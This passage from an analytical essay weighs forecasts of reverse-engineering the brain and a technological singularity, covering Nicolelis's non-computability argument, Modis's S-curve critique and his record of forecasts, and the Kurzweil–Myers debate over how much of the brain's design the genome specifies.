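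Like Watts's auditory system, though, the pancreas is an easier case than the cortex, because engineers knew what to reproduce: insulin has to keep blood glucose within a known range, and a blood test shows whether it does. Even that knowledge took time. In 1889 Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering found that removing a dog's pancreas caused diabetes, but researchers did not isolate insulin until 1921, and American regulators approved the first device that adjusted insulin automatically in 2016. For most of the cortex, nobody can specify an equivalent of the glucose range. The example therefore counters the claim that engineers must understand every part, but not the claim that scientists must first discover the function and that such discoveries come slowly.

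A brake also need not stop exponential growth. With diminishing returns of the kind already described for computing, understanding would still grow exponentially as long as research effort did. To get Linden's straight line, the cost of each further unit of understanding must itself rise exponentially. Suppose U measures understanding, research effort, including better instruments, grows as E₀e^(gt), and the cost of a unit rises as e^(bU), where b sets how steeply it rises:

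dU/dt = E₀e^(gt) / e^(bU)

In the long run, U then grows by about g/b units a year. Allen and Greaves make a reasonable case that each further unit gets harder to gain, but they give no figures for how fast the difficulty rises, and the whole dispute depends on that rate. AI Impacts similarly concluded that without comparable measures of achievements and rates of progress, a reader can't tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will miss a particular date.

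### What linear understanding would look like

"Linear" in Linden's essay is a professional's judgement rather than a measurement, because understanding has no agreed unit. The choice of unit could even determine whether growth looks linear or exponential. If every doubling of the data adds one equal step of insight, insight grows linearly while the data grow exponentially. On a scale where each step counts twice as much as the one before, the same discoveries would show exponential growth.

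A delay between data and insight also makes it unreliable to judge progress from a single moment. Suppose that data double every year and that scientists take ten years to digest them. Insight would then reflect only the data available ten years earlier, about a thousandth of the current amount, and researchers would see an enormous backlog of unexplained measurements. Yet insight would be growing exponentially, at the same rate as the data. Linden's contrast between a lake of data and a puddle of knowledge is therefore consistent with both his view and Kurzweil's, and only measurements over time could distinguish between the two.

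Some measures, such as counts of published papers, are easy to take but unsuitable because they mostly reflect how much work people are doing. A better test of understanding is how accurately a model predicts a neuron's response to a picture or sound that was not used to train the model. But this score can't exceed 100 percent, so it would level off even if progress were perfect. Researchers would have to track the remaining error and check whether it halves at regular intervals.

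Another measure, based on Kurzweil's own method, is the number of brain regions for which researchers have a functional model that passes tests against the living tissue, as Watts's auditory model did. Kurzweil counted several dozen in 2001, out of several hundred. If those figures are rounded to 40 and 400, doubling the count about every seven years would have covered the whole brain by 2025, while adding one region a year would take until about 2361. Independent biologists could repeat the count every few years with the same pass mark, and even a rough count would distinguish between forecasts so far apart. The choice of pass mark would matter a great deal, because a model can reproduce some of a region's signals without capturing what the region is for.

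A panel could also agree in advance on a list of open questions, such as how the brain stores a particular memory, and record when researchers answer them. Either method would need a long record, because over a single doubling an exponential curve stays within about 6 percent of the straight line between its end points, and judges would probably disagree by far more than that. The landmark discoveries that Allen and Greaves mention are too few and too unequal to fit a curve to.

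The lack of a measure of understanding is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for his critics, because he named a year and can't calculate one without knowing how fast understanding grows. Linden only has to give a good reason to doubt that understanding grows as fast as the data, and he does so with the example of the genome.

### The unread code

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan observed that believers in the singularity tend to be computer specialists, and he contrasted their confidence with how little neuroscientists know about the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in neurons, called spikes, represent perceptions, memories and decisions.

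Neuroscientists have known since the 1920s that many sensory neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger. Ten spikes in one second convey a single number if only the rate matters, but they can form about 2.6 × 10²³ different patterns if the timing of each spike matters to the millisecond. Researchers have found evidence for both kinds of code in different parts of the nervous system, and groups of neurons may jointly carry information that no single neuron carries. Researchers could not determine which of these features the brain uses from a perfect recording of every spike alone. And if experience shapes the code, a method for decoding one person's memories may not work for another's.

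This worry motivated Horgan's attack on Sejnowski, who had written that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming "increasingly plausible". In *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, published in Scientific American, Horgan mocked the inference that because scientists are learning more about the brain and computers are getting more powerful, computers will soon mimic the brain.

The neural code is partly understood, however. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, and many deaf people learn to understand speech through them. The pulses imitate the natural code only crudely, and the listener's brain makes up much of the difference by adapting. An emulation might also work without its makers being able to read the code, just as a clerk can copy a letter in a foreign language. But the makers would still need to know whether millisecond timing matters before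 they could decide what to copy, so Horgan's objection still applies to emulation, though less strongly.

Horgan also based an objection on consciousness, which no accepted theory explains in terms of the activity of cells. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers who took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, considered such objections irrelevant. They argued that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and that chess programs already pursue goals without consciousness (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012). This argument defends Kurzweil's forecast of capable machines, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to survive as a computer file, because an unconscious copy would be useless to that person.

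### The claim that no computer could do it

Nicolelis thinks the brain will never be reverse-engineered, whereas Linden, Allen and Greaves expect success in the distant future. At a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2013, he said that the brain is not computable and that no engineering can reproduce it. He argued that the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. In a nonlinear interaction, the effect is not proportional to the cause, so a tiny change can have large consequences. He compared the brain to the stock market, whose movements nobody can compute in advance.

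He developed the argument with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). Dantas, who reviewed the book, describes Cicurel as one of the founders of the Blue Brain project, which set out to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering. According to the Nicolelis Lab, the book refutes the idea that any Turing machine could simulate the human brain's capacities. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so any limit on what it can compute also applies to all digital computers, however fast. Nicolelis (2018) repeated the claim in *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated*.

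The book treats the brain as a hybrid. Spikes behave roughly like digital signals, while the electromagnetic fields that neurons generate act as an analogue computer, which works with continuously varying quantities. Cicurel and Nicolelis hold that these fields carry information that no string of digits can capture. They call this information Gödelian, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* lists further themes, including a distinction between organisms and mechanisms, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's idea that evolution would take a different course if it happened again. The book also offers 23 predictions that experimenters could use to falsify its theory.

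The usual reply to the 2013 argument is that an unpredictable process can be computable. The rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is nonlinear and chaotic, yet any calculator can follow it. An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ swamps the result after about fifty steps. Similarly, weather models can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town three months from now, but they produce realistic weather. A brain emulation would also drift away from the original person's exact future, as that person's own future would if one neuron fired differently today. The emulation would fail only if it stopped behaving like a person with that character and those memories.

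Strict non-computability is much rarer. Turing proved, for example, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Every computing system built so far, including quantum computers, can compute only what a Turing machine can, although some would be far faster than others. This supports the view that the brain has the same limits, but doesn't prove it. *Church-Turing and neurobiology*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, quotes a computing textbook's view that brains quite possibly perform computations no Turing machine can express.

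Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove. It would supply the missing proof only if someone showed that human reasoning is consistent and can recognise truths that no such system can prove. People are often inconsistent, and nobody has shown that they can recognise such truths. Gould's argument that evolution would turn out differently if rerun is no obstacle to emulation either, since an emulator would only have to copy the brain that evolution produced.

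The psychologist Gary Marcus defended the opposite view in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015). He admitted that earlier comparisons have aged badly, such as Descartes's comparison of the brain to a hydraulic pump and Freud's to a steam engine. But he argued that a computer is a system that takes in information, encodes it and transforms it, and that the brain fits this description even if it looks nothing like a laptop. Marcus is probably right on so broad a definition, but we can learn little from it about how hard the brain would be to simulate.

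Nicolelis has better support when he criticises particular projects. In an interview with Noema, he criticised the Human Brain Project, a European programme that was conceived by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and began in 2013. Many neuroscientists who consider the brain computable thought its simulation plans premature. Nicolelis's own laboratory, however, relies on computing parts of what the brain does. One of its implants let a monkey control a computer avatar, which requires software that translates the firing of neurons into intended movements. Such decoders handle a small part of the brain's activity, so they don't contradict his claim about the whole brain.

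The claim about analogue fields is the part of the theory that experiments could settle. A digital computer would fail to simulate a continuous quantity only if the result depended on digits far beyond any practical rounding. Brain tissue is noisy because molecules jostle and ion channels open and close at random, and this noise should erase the later digits of any voltage or field. If so, a computer that tracks the fields to a precision somewhat finer than the noise loses nothing the brain could use. Cicurel and Nicolelis would need to find a brain process that depends on those later digits despite the noise.

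## The objection that exponential growth turns into an S-curve

Most of the neuroscientists accepted Kurzweil's trends in computing but disputed the conclusions he drew from them about the brain. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, disputes the trends themselves. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) called the book one of the most serious on its subject but complained that Kurzweil neglects natural laws, precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty.

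Modis treats the S-curve as a natural law. If every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve, no trend can keep accelerating until it reaches a singularity.

### The logistic equation

The simplest S-curve follows from one assumption, which Modis (2012) sets out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. A rumour, for example, spreads fastest when many people know it and many others have yet to hear it. If X is the size of the growing quantity, M its ceiling and α its early growth rate, then

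dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and X grows exponentially. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is the logistic curve

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, at which X has reached half its ceiling and is adding the most per year.

Far back in time, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference. Dropping it leaves the exponential that matches the early part of the curve, E(t) = Me^(α(t − t₀)). Dividing this by X gives

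E/X = 1 + e^(α(t − t₀))

If p = X/M is the share of the ceiling that X has reached, the logistic formula can be rearranged to give e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). The exponential is therefore higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p) times the S-curve's height. The gap is 11 percent when X has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, 33 percent at a quarter of the ceiling, and 100 percent at the midpoint.

Modis thinks most people would consider a gap of 15 percent too large to overlook. It appears at p = 13 percent, since 0.13/0.87 is about 0.15. He infers that the ceiling is about seven times the level at which the two curves visibly part. (The exact figure is 1/0.13, or 7.7.)

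The algebra is correct. A trend that still matches its exponential to within 15 percent has reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can still grow at least 7.7-fold. But this is only the minimum remaining growth, and critics of Kurzweil such as Modis need a maximum to rule out a singularity.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Modis looks for his maximum in what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of an exponential, the point where the curve seems to turn sharply upward. He first shows that no such point exists. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend depends on the height of the chart. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it seems to take off around year 7 on a chart that goes up to 1,000, but around year 17 on a chart that goes up to a million.

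Modis then redefines the knee as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a serious impact on society, and he places it between 10 and 13 percent of the ceiling. Above 13 percent, the process no longer looks exponential. He bases the lower limit on an analogy with infant mortality. Rabbits can eat a seedling under a tenth of its final height, and he argues that a process at the same stage can't matter much to society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short version of the argument, he concludes that a trend now approaching its knee can grow only another seven- to tenfold, which he doesn't find alarming.

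Real cases contradict the lower limit. Modis himself dates the knee of US oil production to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Cumulative production was then only 7 percent of the ceiling he fitted, which left room for fourteenfold growth. The gap is much larger in computing. Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, and by then personal computers had already transformed offices and publishing. Thirty years later a single chip could hold 92 billion transistors, so the Pentium had less than 0.01 percent of the number since reached. Without the lower limit, the equation sets no maximum on future growth.

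### One set of data, many ceilings

The example in the table shows why we can't determine an S-curve's maximum from early data. Each column follows an S-curve that starts at about 1 and doubles every year at first.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,023 |
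| 15 | 970 | 7,662 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 999 | 9,906 | 511,856 |

In year 5 the highest and lowest values differ by about 3 percent, although the ceilings differ a thousandfold. A forecaster whose measurements are accurate to 5 percent therefore cannot tell which ceiling is correct.

Modis has run into this problem with population data. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) fits an S-curve to world population since 1950 and gets about nine billion people in 2040, with growth nearly over. In 2012 he fitted one to the previous two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. That ceiling is almost 200 times the 2040 forecast, a difference far greater than the uncertainty he gave for it, which was up to 75 percent either way. He suggested that both curves could be right if the present one is a step toward the larger one, though he considered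 any forecast for 2700 far-fetched.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't justify either Kurzweil's assumption that the ceiling is far away or Modis's that it is near. Both need evidence about what would stop the growth. Kurzweil's evidence is the physical limits on computation, which by his calculation leave room for a further improvement of several trillionfold, about as much as computing has already achieved.

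Modis expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before then, just as they stopped demanding faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. He thinks computing will fall short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ calculations per second by a factor of at least 10²⁵. Demand can limit a technology, but Modis does not identify anything that would limit the useful amount of calculation the way roads and drivers limit the useful speed of a car, or fingers limit the useful size of a calculator.

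### The quarrel over milestones

Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about the 28 historical milestones that Kurzweil took from Modis as evidence of acceleration. Modis compiled the list for a 2002 paper from fifteen timelines, only twelve of which he considers independent. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online, and Modis's own guesses. Together the timelines contained 302 events. Modis looked for clusters among the dates and averaged each cluster to produce the milestones, which run from the big bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

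To get from dates to amounts of change, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important. If I is that common importance and Δt the time to the next milestone, each milestone introduces a change of

ΔC = I/Δt

Halving the gap between two dates doubles the change, so the measure contains no information beyond the dates. It also depends on the assumption that the invention of sex and the invention of the printing press matter equally.

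Modis fitted two curves to these values, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, which peaked in the mid-1990s. The bell curve fitted the past slightly better, though he admitted that this was weak evidence. The exponential predicted the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the bell curve predicted them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. When Modis (2020) revisited the forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he gave the exponential's dates as 2008, 2015 and 2018. He had seen no milestone in any of those years and took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity.

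His exponential is steeper than the name suggests. It multiplies the change by about 2.1 at each milestone, so each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. These shrinking gaps add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would arrive before about 2022. Kurzweil had never forecast that, and he had called it invalid to extend the milestone chart into the future at all. The missing milestones are still evidence against Kurzweil's more modest claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If one milestone arrived between 1950 and 1995 and the rate doubled each decade, the next would have been due around 2005, with three more by 2018.

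Andrey Korotayev, who studies mathematical patterns in long-run history, reached a similar conclusion about the shape of the curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted Modis's dates with a hyperbola, a curve that does become infinite at a definite time:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per hundred years in 1829. It accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil wrongly called this pattern exponential.

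He then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked without knowing of Modis and used none of the same sources. Only one event has roughly the same name and date in both lists, yet the best-fitting hyperbola for Panov's list becomes infinite in 2027. Korotayev had many objections to how both men chose and dated their milestones, but the agreement between the two curves persuaded him that the acceleration was real.

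Korotayev reads the years 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point after which development slows down, and he does not expect anything to become infinite. He reasons from world population, which followed a hyperbola for centuries. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that this curve would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve in the early 1970s, and in October 2026, a few weeks before that date, it is growing by less than 1 percent a year.

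The shape of both lists may come from the way people remember the past. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied on Edge that the exponential trends became clearer as he added more points, and that no calculating device of 1901 could compete with one of 2001 on price and performance. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can add more machines to the chart and check, but it doesn't work for milestones, because nobody can list every event in history.

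Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that forgetting older events could by itself produce the apparent acceleration.

If people remember as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 10 and 100 years ago, and so on back, the number of remembered events per year is inversely proportional to their age. This is Korotayev's hyperbola, which reaches infinity at the moment when someone compiles the list. Modis and Panov both published their lists in the early 2000s, and the dates calculated for the infinite point are all close to then on a scale of billions of years. Panov's own method gave 2004. Two lists from different sources can still share this bias toward recent events. Von Foerster's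 population figures don't depend on memory, so they are better evidence of past acceleration, though only in population.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) answers that the most important milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mainly on those since the Renaissance. This reduces the concern about forgotten milestones in the recent past, but it does not establish which recent events will still look important in a few centuries.

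The same paper counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years before the bell curve's date of 2033. Modis also rebuilt the list, which now has 14 milestones, starts with the domestication of fire and draws on 128 events, including 25 that he obtained from ChatGPT and then checked. The revision shows how uncertain the older dates are. It moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and the emergence of Homo sapiens from 555,000 to 300,000 years ago, which reversed their order.

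Modis considers his conclusion reinforced. He places AI at the peak of the curve and expects the next milestone, around 2050 to 2052, to bring less change than AI. But this decline comes entirely from the bell curve he chose to fit, since the dates show no sign of one. From the industrial revolution to AI, the gaps between successive milestones in the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it.

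### Curves that follow curves

Kurzweil's paradigm argument already allows for S-curves. In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he accuses Modis of borrowing this point from Kurzweil's own book to attack a claim Kurzweil never made. He says the law of accelerating returns covers only basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar. Several of Modis's counterexamples, including car accidents and deaths from AIDS, have nothing to do with information technology. Kurzweil also rejects the number of internet users as a measure because any count of people must level off, and the number of transistors on a chip because it belongs to a single paradigm.

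He adds that hardware is only part of the progress. In an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another but denies that they can do so without end. He thinks a series of small S-curves traces out a large one, which has its own ceiling. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for instance, took three centuries and came in four waves, but the number of elements is finite. By his calculation, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards either end. In his example, a worker loading computers onto trucks who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to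 could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

The method failed when Modis applied it to Microsoft Windows. He measured how long each version lasted before the next. Windows XP had lasted longest, Vista only 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 was heading for 53 percent. He concluded that XP marked the midpoint, that Windows would be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted by 2012, and that its growth would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 lasted longer than XP, with more than six years between its release in July 2015 and the release of Windows 11 in October 2021, so by his own rule Windows had not yet reached its midpoint when he thought it had passed it.

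Modis also claims that growth slows between one curve and the next. In a smooth series, he says, a period of slow growth lasts about as long as the period of fast growth before it. American oil production, which he used as a model S-curve, later followed this pattern. Annual output peaked in 1970, fell for most of the next four decades and then rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 13 million in 2024, as companies learned to extract oil from shale. Modis would expect the long lull, and Kurzweil would expect a new technique to lift output above the old peak, as shale extraction did. Kurzweil's record of computing prices has no lull as long, even though the hardware changed four times.

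The early part of a large S-curve made of small ones also looks exponential, so Modis can't determine its ceiling from the series of small curves any better than he could determine their ceilings. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini object that Modis treats the S-curve as a law of nature. They accept it for quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of a population, but argue that applying it to the whole of history assumes what he is trying to explain.

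The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity, commented on Modis's chapter that the critical question is how much computing and software it takes to create superhuman intelligence. If growth levels off above that level, the singularity can still happen.

### Modis's forecasts against the record

Modis has published numbers and dates, so readers can check his forecasts as they can Kurzweil's. He expected the S-curve for transistors to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He imposed this date on the fit rather than deriving it from the data, and called it conservative. He based the height of the ceiling on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips. Three doublings would be a factor of eight, but Modis expected less because growth had to slow down gradually. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson processor, released in 2012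 with 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was below about 25 billion.

Amazon's Graviton2 server processor passed that level in 2019 with about 30 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023. The count doubled nearly five times in eleven years, or once every 27 months, which is only slightly slower than Moore's two years. Part of the increase came from processors including more components, since Apple's chip also contains a large graphics section. Manufacturers now also join chips together, which gave Nvidia's Blackwell 208 billion transistors in 2024. Modis used Intel's processors, and Intel has largely stopped publishing counts, so nobody can extend his series exactly. But even a single piece of silicon has now held more than three times as many transistors as his ceiling. The curve may still flatten by the end of the decade, at a much higher level than he forecast.

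Modis announced in 2005 that the internet rush was over. In 2012 he restated his forecast, saying that internet use had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. He expected use in the rest of the world to rise from 18 to 33 percent within ten years, then pause until poorer countries had built the necessary infrastructure. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising, though they note that Modis had called his forecast notional.

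The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimated that 5.3 billion people were online in 2022, or 66 percent of the world's population. Excluding the United States and the European Union, the share was still above 60 percent, almost twice the level at which Modis expected a pause. By 2025 the ITU's worldwide estimate had risen to about 6 billion.

| Forecast by Modis | What he expected | What happened |
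|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | Ceiling below about 25 billion by the late 2020s | 92 billion on one chip in 2023 |
| Internet use, United States | Ceiling of 72 percent | About 92 percent |
| Internet use, European Union | Little more than 67 percent | More than 90 percent |
| Internet use, rest of the world | 33 percent after ten years, then a pause | More than 60 percent in 2022, no pause |
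| Next milestone in history | Around 2033 | 2023, by his own count |
| AIDS as a share of US deaths | Ceiling of 2.3 percent in the late 1990s | Close to the forecast by 1995, then a decline |

Modis's AIDS forecast was a success. He made it from data up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. He also deserves some credit for his account of internet growth in the United States. The ITU's figures stayed between about 70 and 75 percent from 2007 to 2015 and then rose again, which resembles the lull and second curve he describes, although changes in the surveys may explain part of the jump.

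But his ceilings for internet use were badly wrong, even though internet use suits the logistic equation unusually well. The number of users has an obvious maximum, and growth was well advanced when he made the forecast. He mistook a temporary pause for the end of growth.

Kurzweil can fairly say that transistor counts and internet users are not his measures. For the same reason, Modis's errors about them don't confirm the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil made a similar mistake about transistors, since he expected Moore's law to end by 2019.

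## How much the genome tells us about the brain's complexity

Kurzweil's schedule for understanding the brain also requires it to be simple enough to work out within a few decades. He argues that it is, mainly from the size of the human genome, and this argument led to his sharpest public quarrel with a biologist.

### From base pairs to lines of code

The genome contains about three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole sequence carries six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. In Ganapati's report of the August 2010 talk, Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. He says that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, reduces it to about 50 million, and he assigns half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. At 25 bytes per line, that is a million lines of code, which Sejnowski agreed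 might be enough to simulate a brain.

Kurzweil (2007) gave a fuller version in an earlier talk. He compared the genome to the six-character formula that, applied repeatedly, produces the endlessly detailed figure called the Mandelbrot set. He then used the example of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He said that a few tens of thousands of bytes in the genome specify four types of neuron, their arrangement in a module, and the repetition of that module ten billion times with some random variation.

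Kurzweil uses the size of the genome as an upper bound on the information in the brain's design. He reasons that if a genome of a certain size is enough to grow a brain, the brain's design can't contain much more information than the genome does. He doesn't propose to obtain the design by decoding DNA.

Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is too low for lossless compression. He points to the Alu sequence, which he says occurs 300,000 times, but the copies have mutated separately, and a compression program has to record how each one differs. Programs designed for DNA still need about 1.6 bits per letter, or 600 million bytes for the whole genome. Counting only the DNA that natural selection preserves gives a figure close to Kurzweil's. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this DNA makes up 8.2 percent of the genome, or about 60 million bytes. The correction makes little difference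 to his conclusion. Even if all 600 million bytes described the brain, they would be equivalent to 24 million lines of code, fewer than the Linux kernel has.

### Tools and conditional rules

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with conditional rules that make cells respond to their surroundings. Each cell's response changes the conditions for its neighbours, and the brain develops from the accumulated history of a few hundred billion cells. In his terms, the genome is only the data, and the program is the organism's development.

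Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps to control cell growth, and biologists can explain how only by describing its interactions with several other proteins, which they discovered by altering one protein and measuring the effect on the others. The 12-byte figure is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because three DNA letters encode each amino acid, so RHEB's sequence takes up 138 bytes. Little of that would compress, since the savings come mostly from repetitive DNA. Even so, nobody can work out the protein's role in the cell from those 138 bytes.

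He also noted that predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which he called an essential first step, was still an unsolved problem. He predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. In November 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Myers's prediction was still right, since a protein's shape is far from a complete description of its functions. But AlphaFold got past his first step by learning from the many structures that laboratories had already measured, without simulating how a protein folds.

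### Where the bound holds and where it leaks

Kurzweil replied within days that he had used the genome figure to answer people who thought a brain-like system would need trillions of lines of code, and had never proposed it as a strategy for reverse-engineering. Myers had misreported him on this point by writing as though Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development from a DNA sequence. Ganapati's article encouraged the mistake by introducing the arithmetic as an estimate of the code needed for a simulation. Myers also left out Kurzweil's statement, quoted in the article, that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

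Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, accepted that Kurzweil wasn't proposing to decode the genome, but disputed his upper bound on the brain's complexity. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions add more information, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple.

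The comparison works because Word comes from outside the processor. Programmers wrote it and somebody installed it. Interactions among a system's own parts are different. However intricate they become, anyone who has the starting state and the rules can regenerate the result, so the interactions add nothing to the length of the shortest description. Information theorists call that length the Kolmogorov complexity, K. For a newborn's brain B, and ignoring a small constant,

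K(B) ≤ G + S + E + R

where G is the information in the genome, S describes the fertilised egg and the chemical rules its molecules follow, E is what the surroundings contribute, and R is a record of the chance events during development. Kurzweil counts only G, so he needs the other three terms to be small or irrelevant to the design.

S is probably small. Recording the amounts of 20,000 kinds of molecule in each of a hundred compartments of the egg, at two bytes per amount, would take four million bytes.

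R would be enormous for any particular brain. Myers pointed out that pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex, share a general form but differ individually in ways the genome does not specify. Kurzweil can reply that a design needs to specify only the limits within which chance operates. Identical twins give this reply some support, since their brains both work despite being wired differently from nearly the same genome. The reply fails for whole-brain emulation, which has to reproduce one person's wiring, including the parts that arose by chance.

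Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, objected that no brain exists before this interaction. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella mostly sided with Myers, but found him too harsh.

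Novella is right about development, but a brain can depend on input without getting much of its design from that input. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that kittens raised with one eye closed lose most of the cortex's response to that eye. Almost any ordinary scene would have prevented the loss, and a machine could get equivalent input from a camera. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* makes a similar point about genes, which "code" for proteins only in an environment that supplies the right resources. An engineer would have to provide such conditions, but would not have to include every sight and sound in the design.

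Novella also doubted that the brain's modules simply repeat, because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. He considered the primary visual cortex an unusually easy case, with neurons that form a grid corresponding to the visual field. Kurzweil's figure of ten billion repeats for the cerebellum's module is certainly too high if each copy includes a Purkinje cell, the type that carries the output of the cerebellar cortex. Humans have only about 15 million of these cells.

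Despite these objections, Kurzweil's bound still holds as a rough limit on the information in a generic newborn brain. Myers's objection also holds in one respect, because knowing this limit doesn't help much in estimating how hard the design is to find.

### A rule eight bits long

The length of the shortest description, the work of running it and the work of discovering it from its output are separate quantities, and any of them can be large while another is small. One simple kind of cellular automaton, for example, consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits describe the whole rule. The rule below is called Rule 30 because its eight outputs, read as a binary number, equal 30.

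| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule turns a single 1 in a row of 0s into 111, then 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The pattern soon looks so disordered that the software package Mathematica used its centre column to generate random numbers.

Running the rule takes far more work than writing it down. The direct method of finding the centre cell after a million steps fills in a triangle of up to a trillion cells. In 2019 Stephen Wolfram, who first studied the rule, offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth centre cell must take at least about n operations.

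How hard the rule is to discover depends on what the observer sees. The first five rows contain every neighbourhood, so someone who watches them appear can read the rule's table from them. Someone who sees only the millionth row has to guess what kind of process made it and test candidate rules by running them. This is feasible with 256 possible rules. But if each cell depended on seven cells instead of three, a rule would take 128 bits, or 16 bytes, to specify, and there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ rules, too many to search exhaustively. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 25 million bytes.

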